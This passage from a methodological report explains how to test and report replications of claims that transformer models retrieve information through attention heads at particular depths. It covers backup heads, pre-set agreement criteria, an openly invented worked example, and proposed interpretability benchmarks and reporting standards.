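The second column of results is necessary because removing heads one group at a time misses backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had documented eight backup heads. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a backup above another head only 60% of the time, hardly better than chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after removing the three primary heads raised this to 94%.

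*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* measured how much such backups compensate when retrieval heads are masked. Masking five or more of the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B made other heads start copying, including, on average, between 4.5 and 7 of the usual top 20. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20. This is evidence against treating any two lists of retrieval heads as interchangeable, at least for literal copying.

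The experiment would also need a positive control like Makou and colleagues', with a small model trained to retrieve in two known ways, and it would need enough prompts to detect a loss the replicator has specified in advance. Without these, a finding of "no difference" between two lists could mean the test was too weak to detect one.

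## Deciding whether a replication succeeded, and reporting it

A replicator may find retrieval heads in a new model and show that the model depends on them, but the heads may be at a different depth than in the original study. The result would replicate a claim that such heads exist but not a claim about their depth, so the replicator has to choose the claim and the criteria for success before seeing the results.

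### What to decide before seeing the results

Existence, location, necessity and specificity each need their own verdict, or a success on existence could hide a failure on location.

The replicator also has to decide how far a result can differ from the original and still agree with it. This margin should be at least as wide as the variation between repeated runs of the original analysis, or even an exact repeat could fail. How much wider it can be depends on how the claim will be used. A shift of two layers hardly matters to a claim about the middle of a model, but an engineer who trims the memory of every head outside a list needs that list to be right. It helps to leave a gap between agreement and disagreement, so that borderline results count as undecided.

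A failure to find retrieval heads means little unless the same method and set-up can find them where they are known to exist. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuit-discovery methods on a model they had trained to copy names through a known circuit. They scored each method on how well it ranked the circuit's edges above all others, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Patching every edge in turn measures each edge's effect exactly and was among the best methods on GPT-2 small, but it scored only 0.28 on this model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples.

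For retrieval heads, one positive control is a small model with planted retrieval heads. Another is the original model, where the replicator's own code should recover the original finding. The new model must also pass the needle test before any ablation. If a control fails, the replicator should classify the result as "not tested" rather than as a disagreement.

Replicators also need a rule for mixed results. They should count models from one family as one test, and say in advance how they will interpret the result if two detection methods disagree. For larger sets of analyses, one possible rule, from Mahale, is to accept a statement only if at least 80% of the defensible analyses produce it, or 90% or 95% for stricter purposes.

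### Why "significant again" is a poor criterion for location

Suppose a study claims retrieval heads lie between 50% and 70% of the way through a model. This band contains a fifth of the layers, so about 8 of 40 detected heads would fall inside it if depth made no difference. If a replicator finds 14 there, the result is again significant (p = 0.019), although 26 of the 40 heads are outside the band. With 400 detected heads, 100 in the band would give a p-value of about 0.01, even though three-quarters would be elsewhere.

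The criterion can also reject a result that fits the claim better. If a small model has 8 retrieval heads and 4 are in the band, the p-value is 0.056, so the replication "fails" with a larger share of heads in the right place. (These p-values treat heads as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.)

Significance depends on the number of heads as well as their location, and it only rules out that depth makes no difference. Even a result far above chance can leave the location unsettled. Pairs of Mahale's circuits overlapped, on average, about 45 times as much as random circuits of typical size would, yet 47.9% of the analyses placed the behaviour in early layers and 43.6% in late layers. A better criterion is whether the share of heads in the claimed band, with its uncertainty, falls within limits that the replicator set beforehand.

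### A constructed example

All the models and numbers in this example are invented. The claim is that transformer language models retrieve a needle using attention heads at 50% to 70% of relative depth, that they need these heads to do so, and that their other abilities do not depend on them.

The replicator tests four models from three families: A-7B and A-14B, B-8B and C-8B. Each has 1,000 heads. One detection method is the copy score, and the other measures what a head contributes to the answer's logit. Both methods have recovered the planted heads in a test model, and all four models find at least 95% of needles before ablation. The replicator has fixed these criteria:

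| Statement | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least 10 heads score above the threshold | No head does |
| Location | At least 60% of the detected heads are in the band | At most 40% are |
| Necessity | Ablating the detected heads costs at least 40 points more recall than ablating random heads from the same layers | It costs at most 20 points more |
| Specificity | The same ablation costs at most 5 points more on trivia questions asked without a passage | It costs at least 10 points more |

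Anything in between is undecided. In the results, each loss for random heads is an average over ten draws.

| Model | Method | Heads detected | In the band | Recall lost, detected / random | Trivia accuracy lost, detected / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-7B | Copy score | 40 | 28 (70%) | 85 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| A-7B | Contribution | 40 | 26 (65%) | 80 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| A-14B | Copy score | 50 | 33 (66%) | 78 / 4 | 3 / 2 |
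| A-14B | Contribution | 50 | 31 (62%) | 74 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| B-8B | Copy score | 40 | 26 (65%) | 70 / 5 | 4 / 2 |
| B-8B | Contribution | 40 | 14 (35%) | 76 / 4 | 3 / 2 |
| C-8B | Copy score | 30 | 6 (20%) | 66 / 5 | 21 / 4 |
| C-8B | Contribution | 30 | 3 (10%) | 72 / 6 | 24 / 5 |

The verdicts by family are:

| Statement | Family A | Family B | Family C | Verdict on the general claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
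| Existence | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement | Replicated |
| Location | Agreement | Depends on the method | Disagreement | Not replicated |
| Necessity | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement | Replicated for the detected heads |
| Specificity | Agreement | Agreement | Disagreement | Not replicated |

The results support a narrower claim than the original, that heads found by either method in family A are mostly in the band. One could report that location agreed in five of the eight rows, or in three of the four models using only the copy score. But two of those three models are from family A, and C-8B contradicts the original claim under both methods.

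In B-8B, the two methods may be detecting different stages of retrieval, so anyone making a claim about this model has to say which method they used. The 14 heads in the band were a "significant" result in the earlier calculation, but here that result counts as a disagreement.

The necessity verdict needs care because the replicator ablated all the detected heads, wherever they were. In C-8B, heads outside the band could have caused most of the damage. To test whether the band is necessary, the replicator would have to ablate only the detected heads inside it, then only those outside it.

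Some verdicts are close to the limits. In A-14B, if two more of the 31 heads found by the contribution method had been outside the band, the share would have been 58% and the result undecided. The replicator should therefore repeat the detection with new needles and report how often each verdict changes.

### Standards that researchers have proposed or begun to use

The field does not appear to have an agreed standard for deciding whether a localisation claim has replicated. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem. They propose their own framework, which includes formulas for causal tests. The one for specificity divides the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested:

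$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(\text{target})|}{\sum_{B'} |s(B')|}$$

This specificity score depends on how many control tasks the researcher includes. If ablation lowers performance by 0.8 on the needle test and by 0.1 on each of three control tasks, specificity is 0.73. With ten such control tasks it is 0.44, although the heads are the same. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same control tasks, and it is safer to report the drop on each task separately.

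*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, which shares several authors with the survey, begins with two peer-reviewed studies that contradict each other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) reached different conclusions about how small networks learn group operations (mathematical rules for combining elements). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

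The paper proposes "continuous reviewing" to reveal such conflicts sooner. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform at any time, and the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, so it could warn readers when an assumption turned out to be false.

The paper uses an invented audit to show what this might catch. Researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the headline results, but the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors measure the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the components have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the claim even though the original numbers were reproducible.

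The platform is still a proposal, with no users yet. The paper asks for predefined tolerances but deliberately leaves specific guidelines to the community, so two auditors could follow its advice and still reach different verdicts. It also uses "replication" for repeating the same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under varied conditions, roughly the reverse of the National Academies' definitions. A report should therefore state exactly what its authors repeated and what they changed.

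MIB is already in use, but it scores discovery methods, not claims about places. In its circuit track, it measures how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit $C$ preserves when everything outside it is ablated:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges and combine the results, so a method's score does not depend on one arbitrary cut-off. In another track, they test whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

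MIB covers retrieval only in short prompts. Its tasks include copying a name and answering four-option questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" It also tests stored facts, such as which continent Paris is on, but none of its tasks requires finding a fact in a long text. Lists of retrieval heads would probably score badly in the circuit track for a reason unrelated to retrieval. MIB counts a head as including all its outgoing edges, so a set of whole heads looks large next to a selection of single edges. Because the scores measure behaviour, two methods could also score equally well while pointing to different layers.

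*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Methods that filtered out components with unstable contributions did particularly well at finding circuits, which is a reason to report how stable each head's score is.

Replications also have more places to appear in 2026. The *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, announces a special track on reproducibility and reliability. BlackboxNLP asks participants in the accompanying challenge to test published results against random and trivial baselines, try them on other datasets and languages, and run targeted ablations. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS is trying out an existing reproducibility challenge as an official track, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. Outside interpretability, the *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for ECIR, a conference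 on search technology, states that a reproduction need not succeed to be accepted. Interpretability would benefit from the same rule, because if only successful replications were published, every claimed location would look secure.

### What a report has to contain

*The Story is Not the Science* examined 30 interpretability projects, 10 by people and 20 by AI agents, and found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of them. The rate is high partly because a project passed a check only if it passed in all three automated runs, but many of the failures had ordinary causes, such as missing packages and files. In one project, a reported correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 on repetition, which the evaluators traced to the use of only some of the examples.

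For a claim about retrieval heads, others need at least the following:

- Model: the exact checkpoint and revision, the tokenizer, the numerical precision and the software versions.
- Prompts: the full text as the model received it, including special markers and chat formatting, with a record of which prompts served for detection and which for testing.
- Head scores: the score of every head under every method, including those below the threshold.
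- Thresholds: the values used, when the researcher chose them and which others they tried.
- Ablations: the heads removed, the values put in their place, the prompts behind any averages and the random heads used as controls.
- Excluded samples: each one, with the reason for excluding it.
- Failed runs: crashes, analyses that gave no usable result and detectors that the researcher abandoned.

Full head scores are especially useful because anyone can apply a different threshold without rerunning the model, and a model with 1,024 heads requires only 1,024 numbers per method. The code should also be runnable. When the AI evaluator in *The Story is Not the Science* could not run the code, its agreement with human judges dropped from above 80% to about 45%.

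A report can disclose changes made to the plan during a study. Mahale logged each departure from the registered plan, its date, and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

### What these demands cost

The constructed example has eight combinations of model and method. Testing the detected heads and ten random sets for each combination, on two tasks with 200 prompts each, takes 35,200 runs. An exploratory study that tests the detected heads and one random set, with one model, one method and one task of 200 prompts, takes 400. Checking someone else's work also takes time, and human evaluators in *The Story is Not the Science* spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project.

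If every first look at a model required the full design, researchers would try fewer ideas. A fixed plan can also commit them to a poor detector. Bayram had to try another detector, after seeing a strange result, to discover that the control heads in Mistral probably included retrieval heads. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* considers the objections that standards would restrict research and that the field is too young for them. It answers that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that organising the field will be harder later.

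The argument that replication takes too many resources applies mainly to extra models, methods and random draws. Saving the model version, the prompts and the head scores takes little effort during a study, but recovering them a year later may be impossible. Exploratory papers should therefore include these records too, but can omit the larger experiments if they limit their claims to the model and test they used. A researcher who claims that transformers in general retrieve information at a certain depth should have to meet all the criteria, especially if engineers or auditors will rely on the result.
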